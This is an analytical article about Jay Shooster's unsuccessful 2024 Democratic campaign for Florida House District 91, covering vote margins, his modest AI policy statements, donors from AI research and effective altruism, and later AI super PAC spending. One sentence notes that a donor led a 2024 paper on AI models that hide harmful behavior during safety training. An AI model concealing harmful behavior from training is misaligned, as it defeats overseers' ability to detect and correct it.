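# Jay Shooster's 2024 campaign for the Florida House and the place of AI safety in it

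## What was the race, and who won it?

Jay Shooster, a consumer protection lawyer, ran as a Democrat for Florida House District 91 (HD 91) in 2024. The district is in southern Palm Beach County and includes Boca Raton, Highland Beach and unincorporated areas west of Boca Raton. He lost to the Republican incumbent, Peggy Gossett-Seidman, by about nine percentage points. The race is of interest outside the county because Shooster held a fellowship in artificial intelligence (AI) policy and many of his donors came from a movement that funds work on the risks of AI. Some accounts go further and describe AI safety as central to the campaign.

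AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that people cannot control. It covers technical research, such as methods for testing before release what a system will do, and policy work, such as laws that require developers to run those tests.

Shortly before the election, Florida Politics, a news site that covers the state's government, reported that Shooster had long been involved in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Its members fund much of the work on AI safety and animal welfare. Many of them take well-paid jobs to give away a large part of what they earn, according to the site.

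### The candidates

Shooster, who was 34 at the election, graduated from New York University School of Law in 2016 and made his career in lawsuits against food companies. His firm, Richman Law & Policy, filed several cases for advocacy groups over marketing the groups considered misleading. Companies should not "profit from deceiving consumers about their practices," he said in Jacobs's 2021 New York Times article, *Lawsuits Over ‘Misleading’ Food Labels Surge as Groups Cite Lax U.S. Oversight*. The article cited a law firm's tally of 220 class actions against food and beverage companies in 2020, up from 45 a decade earlier.

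The suits rested on consumer protection, but several of the groups bringing such cases also wanted to protect animals. They argued that deceptive labels prolong mistreatment, because shoppers who believe a company treats its chickens well keep buying from it, and small farmers with better practices lose sales. This is why one article could call Shooster a consumer lawyer and another an animal welfare lawyer. In a candidate survey on *Jay Shooster*, his page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, he said that his work for environmental, animal welfare and labor rights organizations had led companies to remove numerous misleading claims. He had also taught as an adjunct professor at Brooklyn Law School and volunteered for Moms Demand Action, a gun control group, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism.

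Shooster held an AI fellowship in addition to his legal career. When he entered the race, Florida Politics described him as an Artificial Intelligence Fellow at the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University, a public university in Boca Raton. His campaign's news release said that he had advocated responsible regulation of AI and its ethical use in society. The center appears to be the one now called the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, which Florida Atlantic University's *MindFest 2025* describes as a hub for education and interdisciplinary research on how new technology affects society. That subject is much broader than AI safety, and the fellowship alone does not show how much time Shooster spent on preventing catastrophic harm.

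Gossett-Seidman, who was 71, had lived in Highland Beach for 30 years. She had worked as a sportswriter and publicist, then served four years on the town commission before winning the House seat in 2022. In her first two years in the House, she passed eight bills. One of them, a bipartisan measure to unseal grand jury testimony in the case of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, made national news. Another protected voters from accidental changes to their registration when they renewed a driver's license. A third, the Safe Waterways Act, would have streamlined the reporting of contaminated water, but Governor Ron DeSantis, a fellow Republican, vetoed it.

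She also campaigned on the state money she had secured for the district. Florida Politics put the total at $12.3 million, while Rich Pollack, who covered the race for the local newspaper The Coastal Star, reported $10.3 million for Boca Raton and Highland Beach. Pollack's figure leaves out the areas west of Boca Raton, which may explain the whole difference.

She was an awkward target for a Democrat because she had voted against Florida's ban on abortion after six weeks of pregnancy, which most of her party supported. She had, however, spoken in support of the state's earlier 15-week ban, which made no exception for rape or incest, and Shooster criticized her for that. She also voted with her party for permitless carry, which lets people carry a concealed firearm without a permit. She defended the vote by saying the old requirement had inconvenienced only law-abiding citizens. Shooster attacked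 her on guns too, and he emphasized both issues more than AI in his public message.

### The district

Democrats had long treated this part of Palm Beach County as safe. In 2020, Democrat Emily Slosberg won HD 91 with 63.7% of the vote, according to GameTimePA's *2020 Florida State House* (2020). That result is a poor baseline for 2024 because the 2022 redistricting added conservative-leaning coastal neighborhoods, as Pollack reported, and made the seat competitive.

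Counting earlier votes inside the new district lines gives a fairer baseline. Matt Isbell, an elections analyst at MCI Maps, did this for the 2020 presidential election and found that Joe Biden had carried the area by 4.5 percentage points. No incumbent was on the ballot in 2022, so both parties had reason to compete for the seat, and the state Republican organization put money into it. Gossett-Seidman first beat Christina DuCasse by 53% to 47% in the Republican primary, according to Florida Politics' *Peggy Gossett-Seidman gets by political novice in Palm Beach County’s HD 91*.

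In November 2022 Peggy Gossett-Seidman faced Andy Thomson, a Democrat twice elected to the Boca Raton city council. She won by 3.5 points in a race that *Outraised and outspent, Peggy Gossett-Seidman flips district red anyway* (Geggis, 2022) called the county's most expensive for a House seat. Thomson had more money and more prominent endorsements, so Shooster was the second well-funded Democrat in a row to lose to her. DeSantis carried the district by 9.2 points in the governor's race that day, so Thomson lost by almost six points less than Charlie Crist, the Democratic candidate for governor.

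By 2024, registration had shifted further toward Republicans, who made up 35% of the district's voters to the Democrats' 32%. The rest belonged to minor parties or none. A Democrat could win only by taking a clear majority of the unaffiliated voters or winning over some Republicans.

### The campaign and the count

Shooster launched his campaign in June 2023, saying that Tallahassee had "become too extreme for the people it represents." It was his first run for office. The district had no primary on August 20, 2024, because neither Shooster, a Democrat, nor Gossett-Seidman had an opponent left in their own party. He therefore first faced voters in the general election against her on November 5, 2024.

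Gossett-Seidman beat Shooster by 8,807 votes. She received 52,858 votes (54.5%) and he received 44,051 (45.5%), according to Ballotpedia. The county's returns for the district's 72 precincts add up to the same totals.

Florida Republicans did well generally, going from 84 to 86 of the 120 seats in the House, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida House of Representatives elections, 2024*. Results listed by the public broadcaster WUSF (2024) show Republican incumbents beating Democratic challengers in several districts around Orlando. Another incumbent there, Carolina Amesty, trailed the Democrat Leonard Spencer by 237 votes at the time of the report.

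According to the precinct returns, Gossett-Seidman beat Thomson in 2022 by 38,984 votes to 36,361, a margin of 3.5 points. In 2024 she beat Shooster by 9.1 points, so the race moved 5.6 points in her favor. Her own share rose by half that, from 51.7% to 54.5%, because each point she gained was also a point the Democrat lost. Turnout was much higher in the presidential year. Shooster won 7,690 more votes than Thomson had, but Gossett-Seidman added 13,874 to her own total.

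The Democratic share of the vote fell fairly evenly across the district. It dropped from 46.2% to 43.2% inside the city of Boca Raton and from 51.4% to 48.6% in the unincorporated areas to the west, where a Democratic lead of 910 votes became a deficit of 1,157. Highland Beach, where Gossett-Seidman already had almost 59% in 2022, was the only place where the share hardly changed. Thomson carried 35 of the 72 precincts in 2022, and Shooster carried 19 in 2024.

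Once Thomson was off the ballot, the Democrats fell only slightly further in the city than in the west. This is some evidence that his local name doesn't account for the whole difference, since a city councilman's personal following would probably be concentrated in his city. The evidence isn't strong, because people west of the city may have known him too.

### Against the top of the ticket

A local candidate's result depends heavily on how the party's presidential candidate does in the same place, so it is most useful to compare Shooster with Kamala Harris among the same voters. If he ran well ahead of her, his campaign probably won over people who voted for Donald Trump. If he ran level with her or behind, there is little sign that it did.

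The best figures come from the city of Boca Raton, which cast 54% of the district's House vote. In *City of Boca Raton 2024 Presidential Precinct Election Vote Results*, Wood used the county's data to add up the presidential vote in the city's 38 precincts and found 30,159 votes for Trump and 23,401 for Harris. Harris's share of the two-candidate vote was 43.7%. In the House race, Gossett-Seidman received 29,691 votes in those precincts and Shooster received 22,609, or 43.2%, half a point behind Harris's share. Harris and Shooster each carried seven of the 38 precincts.

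The evidence for the whole district is weaker. Akashic's *Florida State House District 91*, a page on an election data site, gives Trump 53.6% and Harris 45.2%. Without minor candidates, Harris's share is 45.7% and Shooster's is 45.5%, so this source also puts him very slightly behind her.

There are good reasons to distrust the site. Its 2020 figure for the district, 56.1% for Biden, is the figure for all of Palm Beach County, as City Stats' *Palm Beach County, FL* shows. A second page, Akashic's *Florida 91st State House District*, has Harris winning the district by 0.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with her loss of the city by more than 12. The 53.6% for Trump is at least plausible, because compared with Isbell's figure for 2020 it implies a swing of about 13 points to the Republicans, close to the county's swing of 12.

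Stet News' *Trump got more votes in Palm Beach County than in nine states* (2024) reported that Trump lost the county by only about 5,500 votes, where Democrats had built leads of at least 95,000 since 1996. That swing made marginal seats there harder for any Democrat to win.

| Contest, within the 2022 boundaries of HD 91 | Winner | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President, 2020 | Biden (D) | 4.5 |
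| Governor, 2022 | DeSantis (R) | 9.2 |
| Florida House, 2022 | Gossett-Seidman (R) | 3.5 |
| President, 2024 | Trump (R) | about 8.5 (weak source) |
| Florida House, 2024 | Gossett-Seidman (R) | 9.1 |

The political climate does not fully explain the result, however. If the 2024 presidential figure is roughly right, the district voted about as Republican at the top of the ticket in 2022 as in 2024. But Gossett-Seidman ran well behind DeSantis in 2022, and in 2024 she ran level with Trump or a little ahead of him. A good number of voters who had split their tickets for Thomson, or voters like them, did not do so for Shooster.

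Gossett-Seidman attributed her win to her record in the Capitol and "hard work and knocking on doors." She told Pollack that she also owed much of her success to the many friends and colleagues who knew her because she had lived in the area for a long time. Pollack's report quotes no explanation from Shooster.

Her account fits part of the evidence. An incumbent who has spent two years securing money and passing bills for her district could well win back people who had voted for DeSantis and then for Thomson. But the same numbers would appear if Thomson had been an unusually strong candidate, or if DeSantis in 2022 had attracted Democrats who still voted for their party further down the ballot. The returns do not show how much each of these causes contributed. In Boca Raton, though, she finished only half a point ahead of Trump, which limits how much her personal appeal can have added to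 the existing Republican vote. Shooster finished no better than Harris, even though Pollack reported that he had far outspent his opponent.

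## What did Shooster tell voters, and where did AI come in?

Shooster's message to voters was mostly about abortion, property insurance and guns. He also said, briefly and in general terms, that he wanted to regulate AI, but it was not one of his main issues.

### The main message

At his launch in June 2023, Shooster spoke of "attacks on women's rights and public education", Florida Politics reported. He also accused the state government of neglecting property insurance, the environment and gun safety, but his criticisms did not include AI.

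Shooster named three main issues in the survey he submitted to Ballotpedia on September 11, 2024. On one of them, reproductive freedom, he wrote that Floridians should make their own decisions about abortion and pregnancy, and he promised to stop politicians from interfering. He did not say whether he would accept any limit based on the week of pregnancy.

He accused the legislature of giving property insurers a "billion-dollar-bailout" and making it easier for them to deny valid claims, while Floridians still paid the highest rates in the country. In the survey he promised to get the crisis under control but did not explain how. He told Florida Politics that the state needed to "get creative" in attracting insurers back, and he criticized Gossett-Seidman for backing concessions to the industry. The last two positions are in some tension, because insurers that have left Florida will probably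 want some concessions before they return.

He was most specific about guns. He supported background checks, a ban on assault weapons and firearm safety courses. He opposed abolishing Florida's minimum age for buying firearms because he said that would let 18-year-olds buy assault rifles. He also wanted police to have enough resources to solve gun crimes and proposed spending on housing, mental health counseling, education and job training to address the causes of crime.

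He used these issues to argue more broadly that many people no longer felt safe or welcome in Florida. When he talked about safety in his main message, he meant safety from violence and hostility. He wrote of retirees who feared that someone would bring a gun to their grocery store or synagogue, and of parents who feared that their children would face hostility for being LGBTQ. He also recalled a resident who, fearing antisemitic attacks, planned to take down a mezuzah, the small case holding verses of scripture that many Jewish families fix to their doorposts.

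His advertising followed the same priorities. According to Florida Politics, his attacks focused on Gossett-Seidman's record on abortion and firearms, and he criticized her vote for permitless carry in ads and social media posts. The Florida House Democratic Campaign Committee, the party's fund for state House races, filed paperwork for television advertising in the last two weeks. One file in the FCC's *Political Files* (2024), a public register kept by the federal broadcasting regulator, names Shooster and Tom Keen, another Democratic House candidate. The file names do not show what the ads were about.

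The endorsements he listed in the survey came from Democratic officeholders, unions and groups that work on abortion, LGBTQ rights, women's issues and guns. None of the groups focused mainly on technology. When Thomson and another Boca Raton council member, Yvette Drucker, endorsed him, he promised "real solutions to the issues that matter most in Boca Raton and beyond," Florida Politics reported. He did not mention AI in that statement either.

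### What he said about AI

At the launch, AI was part of Shooster's biography. His news release mentioned the fellowship and his support for responsible regulation, alongside his law teaching and volunteer work.

He said more in a Ballotpedia survey answer about the policy areas he was passionate about. He put reproductive freedom and the rising cost of living first, then wrote four sentences on AI. He said he was "passionate about the regulation of AI in the state of Florida" and that, as a policy fellow, he wanted to see "potentially transformative technologies like AI" addressed proactively, through policies that promote "safe and ethical AI development." He ended by saying that, as a product of Florida's public schools, he wanted them to prepare the state to lead in responsible AI innovation and deployment.

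Those four sentences take up only 85 words in a survey of roughly 1,200, but they are twice as long as his headline statement on reproductive freedom. He clearly chose to raise AI and had thought about it. But he left it out of the three issues he put first, so a voter who read only those would not have known it interested him.

Florida Politics reported in a profile just before the election that Shooster said Florida should "lead the way" in public investment in technology, including AI and "alternative proteins," which replace traditional animal products. Support for alternative proteins was the more provocative position in Florida, where DeSantis had signed a ban that May on selling meat grown from animal cells.

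His remarks on AI covered both risk and growth. His calls for responsible regulation, ethical use and safe development were about risk. His support for public investment was about growth, and so, mostly, was his hope that Florida's schools would make the state a leader, although he used the word "responsible" there too. These aims are compatible, and a voter could reasonably have concluded that he wanted Florida to get ahead in AI and to be careful about it, which is a much more common position than a special concern with AI safety.

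He also discussed risk only in general terms. In these statements he did not name a bill or a catastrophic danger, or propose a rule on who is liable when an AI system causes harm. He did not say whether "safe" development meant preventing a chatbot from giving bad medical advice or preventing a system from escaping human control.

When Shooster submitted the survey, California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it later that month. A candidate who wanted to campaign on AI safety could have promised a Florida version. But few voters in Boca Raton would have heard of the bill, and a Democrat who needed unaffiliated voters had good reason to write about insurance instead. His silence on the bill in the survey is therefore better evidence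 of his strategy than of his beliefs.

One other passage in the survey may have been partly about AI. Shooster wrote that he hoped to leave a legacy of bipartisan solutions to "extremely important and neglected problems" and to champion causes without a powerful interest group behind them. He gave no examples. Effective altruists commonly choose what to work on by asking how large a problem is, how neglected it is and how easily extra effort could reduce it. Readers who knew the movement would probably have recognized the idea and thought of AI or animal welfare, but other readers would have had no reason to.

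All of these are short written statements or remarks to reporters. Candidates say far more on doorsteps and at forums, and Shooster may have discussed AI in more detail there. After the election he agreed to speak to an effective altruism group in San Francisco about political donations. Dani Habtom, who announced the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, wrote that Shooster would explain why such donations are an extremely effective use of money for effective altruists in the United States, and did not mention AI.

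### The fellowship

Shooster based his claim to expertise in AI mainly on his fellowship at Florida Atlantic University. In the survey he called himself an "Artificial Intelligence Policy Fellow," a more specific title than the one reported at his launch. The title suggests work on law and regulation, but he did not describe any projects or publications there.

The center's interests lean toward philosophy. Its founder and director, Susan Schneider, is a philosophy professor. According to Florida Atlantic University, the questions it explores include how machine intelligence compares with human intelligence and what the self and consciousness are. It also studies how far people can rely on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as sources of knowledge.

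Florida Atlantic University's current list of the center's fellows, which does not include Shooster, has one in quantum consciousness, one in technology, law and policy, and one in "Artificial Intelligence and Global Catastrophic Risk." The center therefore has room for work on the worst outcomes from AI, but Shooster's title does not show that he did such work there.

### How he connected AI to the district

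Shooster had spent years suing companies over misleading claims. In the survey, he wrote that he had taken on big corporations as a consumer protection lawyer and "will do the same against insurance companies." One of his top choices of committee was the Insurance & Banking Subcommittee, where he said he could use this experience. He did not argue in the survey that AI companies needed the same scrutiny, though this would have been an obvious way to make AI a local issue.

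Shooster connected AI to Florida through the state's schools and his fellowship at a university in the district. These ties were real, but they gave voters little reason to think AI would affect their bills or safety.

A year after the election, Florida legislators linked AI to insurance more directly. Representative Hillary Cassel, a Republican, filed HB 527 in November 2025 to ensure that humans make the decisions when insurers deny claims, WUSF reported. Senator Jennifer Bradley, also a Republican, had filed an identical bill in October. Michael Yaworsky, the state's insurance commissioner, did not go as far. He wanted to address disclosure of insurers' AI use, audits of the systems, and a requirement that someone at the company understand what they do.

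Shooster had complained in 2024 that insurers could too easily deny valid claims, so this debate combined his best-developed consumer issue with his interest in AI. In the survey, he discussed insurance and AI in separate answers and did not connect them.

### What a Florida legislator could do about AI

State legislators can regulate many uses of AI, and Florida's had begun to do so before the 2024 election. On April 26, 2024, DeSantis signed HB 919, which requires a disclaimer on certain political ads made wholly or partly with generative AI (software that produces images, sound, video or text). The rule applies when the ad is intended to injure a candidate or to deceive people about a ballot issue. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that nearly half of all states have enacted or proposed laws on such material. The Florida law took effect in time to cover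 Shooster's race.

A second law from that year, SB 1680, created a council to study new technologies, including AI, and to advise the state on buying and regulating them. The law also made it a crime to possess child sexual abuse images generated by AI. Neither law requires developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, the kind of rule that people who work on AI safety have often sought from states.

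Legislators' interest in AI grew quickly after that. By mid-January 2026 they had filed at least 32 AI bills for that year's session, some to promote the technology and some to ban it, according to *Florida's AI Laws Are Stronger Than You Think* (Loesel, 2026). Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Tallahassee, urged legislators to review Florida's existing protections before adding more.

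The main fight was over SB 482, the AI Bill of Rights, which DeSantis championed. A supporter wrote in the Miami Herald that it would give parents clearer authority over children's access to emotionally manipulative chatbots. *Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami Law Review article, raised doubts about compelled speech and about how the state would enforce age checks and consent rules. The Senate passed the bill with bipartisan support, but it stalled in the House, and DeSantis revived it for a special session in late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026). Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) reported that House members had avoided the subject in deference to the White House. President Trump wanted a national standard that would override most state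 laws. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, declined to take up the bill. *Profile in Courage* (2026), published on May 1 by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposed the bill, credited Perez with stopping it in the special session.

On September 8, 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reported that Uthmeier had been investigating OpenAI's ChatGPT since April, and that the inquiry had grown into a criminal probe connected with the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The proposal also covers companies whose platforms scammers use, and Uthmeier wants to explore whether a company could be liable when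 its chatbot gives medical advice without a license.

The winner of HD 91 in 2024 would serve in the House during the 2026 sessions. Shooster would have arrived with more background in AI policy than most new members, and much of the debate turned out to be about consumer protection, which he knew well. But he would have been a first-term Democrat in a chamber where Republicans held more than two-thirds of the seats, and he could not have forced a vote on a bill the Speaker refused to take up. He could have filed his own bills and looked for Republican partners. The Senate's bipartisan vote suggests he might have found some, at least for rules on chatbots and children.

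## Who paid for the campaign, and how did the press report it?

Shooster raised almost $1.1 million, more than three times as much as Gossett-Seidman. Much of it came from outside Florida, and several of his larger donors worked in AI research or for organizations active in AI safety. Reporters noticed the out-of-state money early and later linked part of it to effective altruism, but they did not present him as an AI safety candidate.

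### How much he raised

Shooster was far ahead in fundraising within weeks of his launch. *Jay Shooster says he's raised nearly $300K*, a July 2023 Florida Politics article, reported that more than $220,000 of that total was in his political committee, Future Leaders Florida, and nearly $70,000 was in his campaign account.

Florida let each donor give at most $1,000 to the campaign account, and Florida Politics reported that 38 donations in the third quarter of 2023 reached that limit. A political committee may take donations of any size, so larger checks went there. Shooster opened a second committee, New Future Leaders Florida, in late August 2024.

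The table shows how the totals grew. The figures up to October 2024 come from campaign announcements and filings reported by Florida Politics, and the final figures come from Pollack.

| Date | Raised by Shooster | Raised by Gossett-Seidman |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | nearly $300,000 | $11,500 |
| Spring 2024 | over $516,000 | $52,000 (to the end of 2023) |
| October 4, 2024 | over $800,000 | $226,500 |
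| October 29, 2024 | $895,000 | close to $250,000 |
| Final local report | almost $1.1 million | just over $338,000 |

Gossett-Seidman raised money slowly at first, partly because Florida bars sitting legislators from collecting money during the legislative session. In the fall of 2023 she told Florida Politics that she was preparing her bills and that money was not her focus.

In the last step of the table, Shooster's total rose by about $200,000 after October 29 and his opponent's by almost $90,000, while the spending reported for each rose much less. Late gifts may explain some of this. So may in-kind help, such as staff or advertising paid for by a party, which can count as a contribution without passing through the candidate's bank account. Pollack does not break down the totals.

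Ballotpedia gives much lower figures for Shooster, $580,932 raised and $549,663 spent, and warns that its data may be incomplete. It probably counts only the campaign account. There was a similar gap in the spring of 2024, when the campaign announced its $516,000 but Transparency USA, a site that compiles state campaign filings, showed only $170,167 in contributions to Shooster. The campaign reported $195,000 in the campaign account and $320,000 in the committee. A $25,000 loan from Shooster to his campaign would almost exactly explain the difference between the $195,000 and Transparency USA's figure.

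If Ballotpedia's final figure also covers only the account, the two committees raised about $500,000. This total is plausible because the first committee had raised most of it by spring.

### What the money bought

Shooster spent about $953,000 and Gossett-Seidman $232,000, according to Pollack. That works out to about $21.60 per vote for him and $4.40 for her.

His figure overstates what he spent directly on his own race. Between September 7 and October 4, he gave $175,000 to the state party's House campaign committee, Florida Politics reported. Without that transfer, he spent about $17.70 per vote, still four times her rate. The committee may have spent some of the $175,000 on advertising for him, because later in October it filed paperwork for television ads that named him. His other large payment in that period was $166,000 to Impact Politics, a California firm, for advertising.

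Spending per vote is a crude measure, because most of each candidate's voters would have backed their party's nominee anyway and an incumbent has less need to buy name recognition. But Shooster clearly did not lack money. Thomson had raised $424,297 for the same seat in 2022 and lent his campaign another $30,000. Shooster raised more than twice as much and lost by a wider margin than Thomson did.

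### Donors who worked in AI

Press reports named four donors with jobs in or close to AI research. The earliest was Todor Markov, who gave $10,000 in the campaign's first months. Florida Politics described Markov only as a technical staffer in San Francisco, but The Capitolist's *Upstart Jay Shooster’s HD91 campaign largely underwritten by out-of-state tech, healthcare dollars* identified Markov as a machine learning researcher at OpenAI. That job title does not show whether Markov worked on AI safety.

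Evan Hubinger gave $5,000 in April or May 2024. Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster leads April-May fundraising push for HD 91 with $32K haul* called Hubinger a research scientist in California and a member of the effective altruism movement, but did not name an employer. The donor was very probably the Evan Hubinger who worked at the AI company Anthropic at the time and had led a January 2024 paper on models that hide harmful behavior during safety training.

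The two largest personal checks in the month to October 4, 2024 also came from Californians in effective altruism. Eli Rose gave $8,000 and Eric Neyman gave $5,000. Rose was a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety and other causes. Neyman was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend.

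These four gifts total $28,000, less than 3% of what Shooster raised. The share from people working in AI was probably higher, since reporters named only the more notable donors and described some vaguely. Chris Painter, for example, who gave $5,000 in 2023, appears only as someone "working in tech in San Francisco." None of the reports gives a total for donations from people in AI.

The reports also don't quote any of the four donors on why they gave. Shooster had spent years on cases for animal welfare groups, and the Humane Society Legislative Fund gave him $1,000. Effective altruists and Open Philanthropy also fund animal welfare, so a donor might have given for that reason, or might equally have wanted a Democrat to win a competitive seat. Where a donor worked is not enough to show which reason applied.

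Many of his other large donors had no obvious connection with AI. The largest gift in the first reports, $20,000, came from a nurse practitioner in New York, and a medical practice in New Jersey gave $15,000. Later donors included a photographer in Los Angeles and an investor who had once played high-stakes poker. Florida Politics noted that nobody from real estate, usually a prominent source of political money in the state, had given to him in the third quarter of 2023. Lawyers, scientists and people in technology had given instead.

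### Local money and the incumbent's donors

Shooster also had local support. In April and May 2024 he raised $32,000, mostly from more than 80 individual donors, the overwhelming majority of whom lived in South Florida, though Hubinger's check alone made up almost a sixth of the money. By early October, more than half of the campaign's nearly 1,400 contributions had come from outside the state. The out-of-state share of the money may have been higher, because so many of the biggest checks came from New York and California.

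Gossett-Seidman relied more on organizations and on Florida money than Shooster did. In the last quarter of 2023, she received 23 contributions averaging $1,065, only three of them from individuals, according to Florida Politics. All 84 of Shooster's contributions in those months were personal checks, averaging $493. But in April and May 2024, she too raised most of her money from individuals.

Her corporate donors included Florida Power & Light, Duke Energy, Walt Disney World, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the sugar producers Florida Crystals and U.S. Sugar. She also received $3,500 from Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby that gets most of its funding from six companies, including several of the donors above. State law affects all of these businesses, but the contributions do not show that the money changed her votes. Shooster's contributions also do not show what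 he would have done about AI.

### What the press made of it

The Capitolist, a political news site in Tallahassee, criticized Shooster's donor base from the beginning. It reported on July 12, 2023, that only six of the 49 donations to Future Leaders Florida came from Florida, and that four of those six donors shared his last name. Shooster did not answer its requests for comment.

The count was fair for the political committee, but it didn't cover the campaign account, where small local donors would more likely have given. The article also overstated its case by saying that every top contributor lived outside Florida and worked in technology or healthcare. Florida Politics' list of people who gave $10,000 in the same period includes a retiree in Boca Raton and a student in Palo Alto.

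The Capitolist named OpenAI as Markov's employer and mentioned Shooster's AI fellowship but did not connect the two. It treated the money as a sign of outside interest in a local race, regardless of the donors' aims.

Florida Politics linked Shooster's funding to effective altruism. In its report on April and May 2024, it said the movement was responsible for a "not-insignificant portion" of his funding, and in October it named Rose and Neyman as members. A week before the election, it published a profile that explained what effective altruists believe and why many of them give to candidates, and said that many of his out-of-state donors belonged to the movement. It did not say that they gave because of AI.

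The site mentioned AI in much of its coverage, usually in a line about his fellowship or his support for responsible regulation. A July 2023 photo caption gave AI more weight by listing it with consumer protection and animal welfare as the expertise he wanted to bring to the legislature. None of the three outlets, Florida Politics, The Capitolist and The Coastal Star, called him an AI safety candidate in this coverage.

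Of the two big regional newspapers, the South Florida Sun-Sentinel endorsed Shooster and the Palm Beach Post endorsed Gossett-Seidman, who had once worked there. Florida Politics reported both endorsements but not the papers' reasons, so the endorsements alone don't show how either editorial board regarded Shooster's interest in AI.

Press reports on the race do not describe Gossett-Seidman criticizing Shooster's views on AI or attacking him over money from California, which she could easily have done. She may have raised either subject in mailers or while canvassing.

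### AI money in later elections

After his defeat in November 2024, Shooster made the general case for political donations in a talk to the effective altruism group in San Francisco on August 23. Habtom called him "an EA" in the announcement but gave no year, which must be 2025 or 2026. If it was 2025, the talk came shortly before one of Shooster's own donors began to raise money for candidates known for their work on AI.

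That donor was Neyman, who published appeals in the fall of 2025 for two Democrats running for Congress. They were Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI models, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, Neyman (2025) stressed that the appeal was personal and not made on behalf of effective altruists as a whole. Donors could judge both candidates on the major AI bills they had written, whereas Shooster had never held office and had no such record.

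Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. In *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, Zhou and Gilman (2026) found at least $18 million in spending to back him and $5 million to back her. Their title also lists his experience and head start as advantages.

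Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June 2026. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). By then, individual donors played only a small part in the race. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate, had made it a contest over AI policy.

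Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. These figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to reach a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both sides, about 42% of what the networks spent on all primaries.

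Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the result was not a clear defeat for it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the outcome as proof that industry money works or that future candidates will avoid the issue.

The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Just before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate contest. Stan put AI super PACs' spending over the whole cycle at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

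Both camps also spent money in Florida. In February 2026, Leading the Future announced plans to spend $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor, and Public First spent millions on the other side. The ads from Leading the Future's Republican arm featured Trump's endorsement of Donalds and avoided AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). Shooster's advertising had also focused on other issues, although he had raised AI elsewhere.

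The money also reached Shooster's part of the state. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $1.48 million from super PACs it classes as "pro-safety" in the race for Florida's 25th Congressional District, which runs along the coast from Delray Beach to Miami Beach and includes Highland Beach and coastal Boca Raton. The groups spent $764,854 to support Scott Singer, a former mayor of Boca Raton, and $715,675 to oppose Daniel John Franzese.

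Singer won the Republican primary in August (Gillespie, 2026, *Rep. Moskowitz fends off progressive challenger in FL-25 Democratic primary contest*). In November he lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democratic congressman who had endorsed Shooster for the state House (Gillespie, 2026, *Democrat Rep. Jared Moskowitz wins newly created 25th district*). The pro-safety groups had spent more on that race than Shooster raised for his entire campaign.
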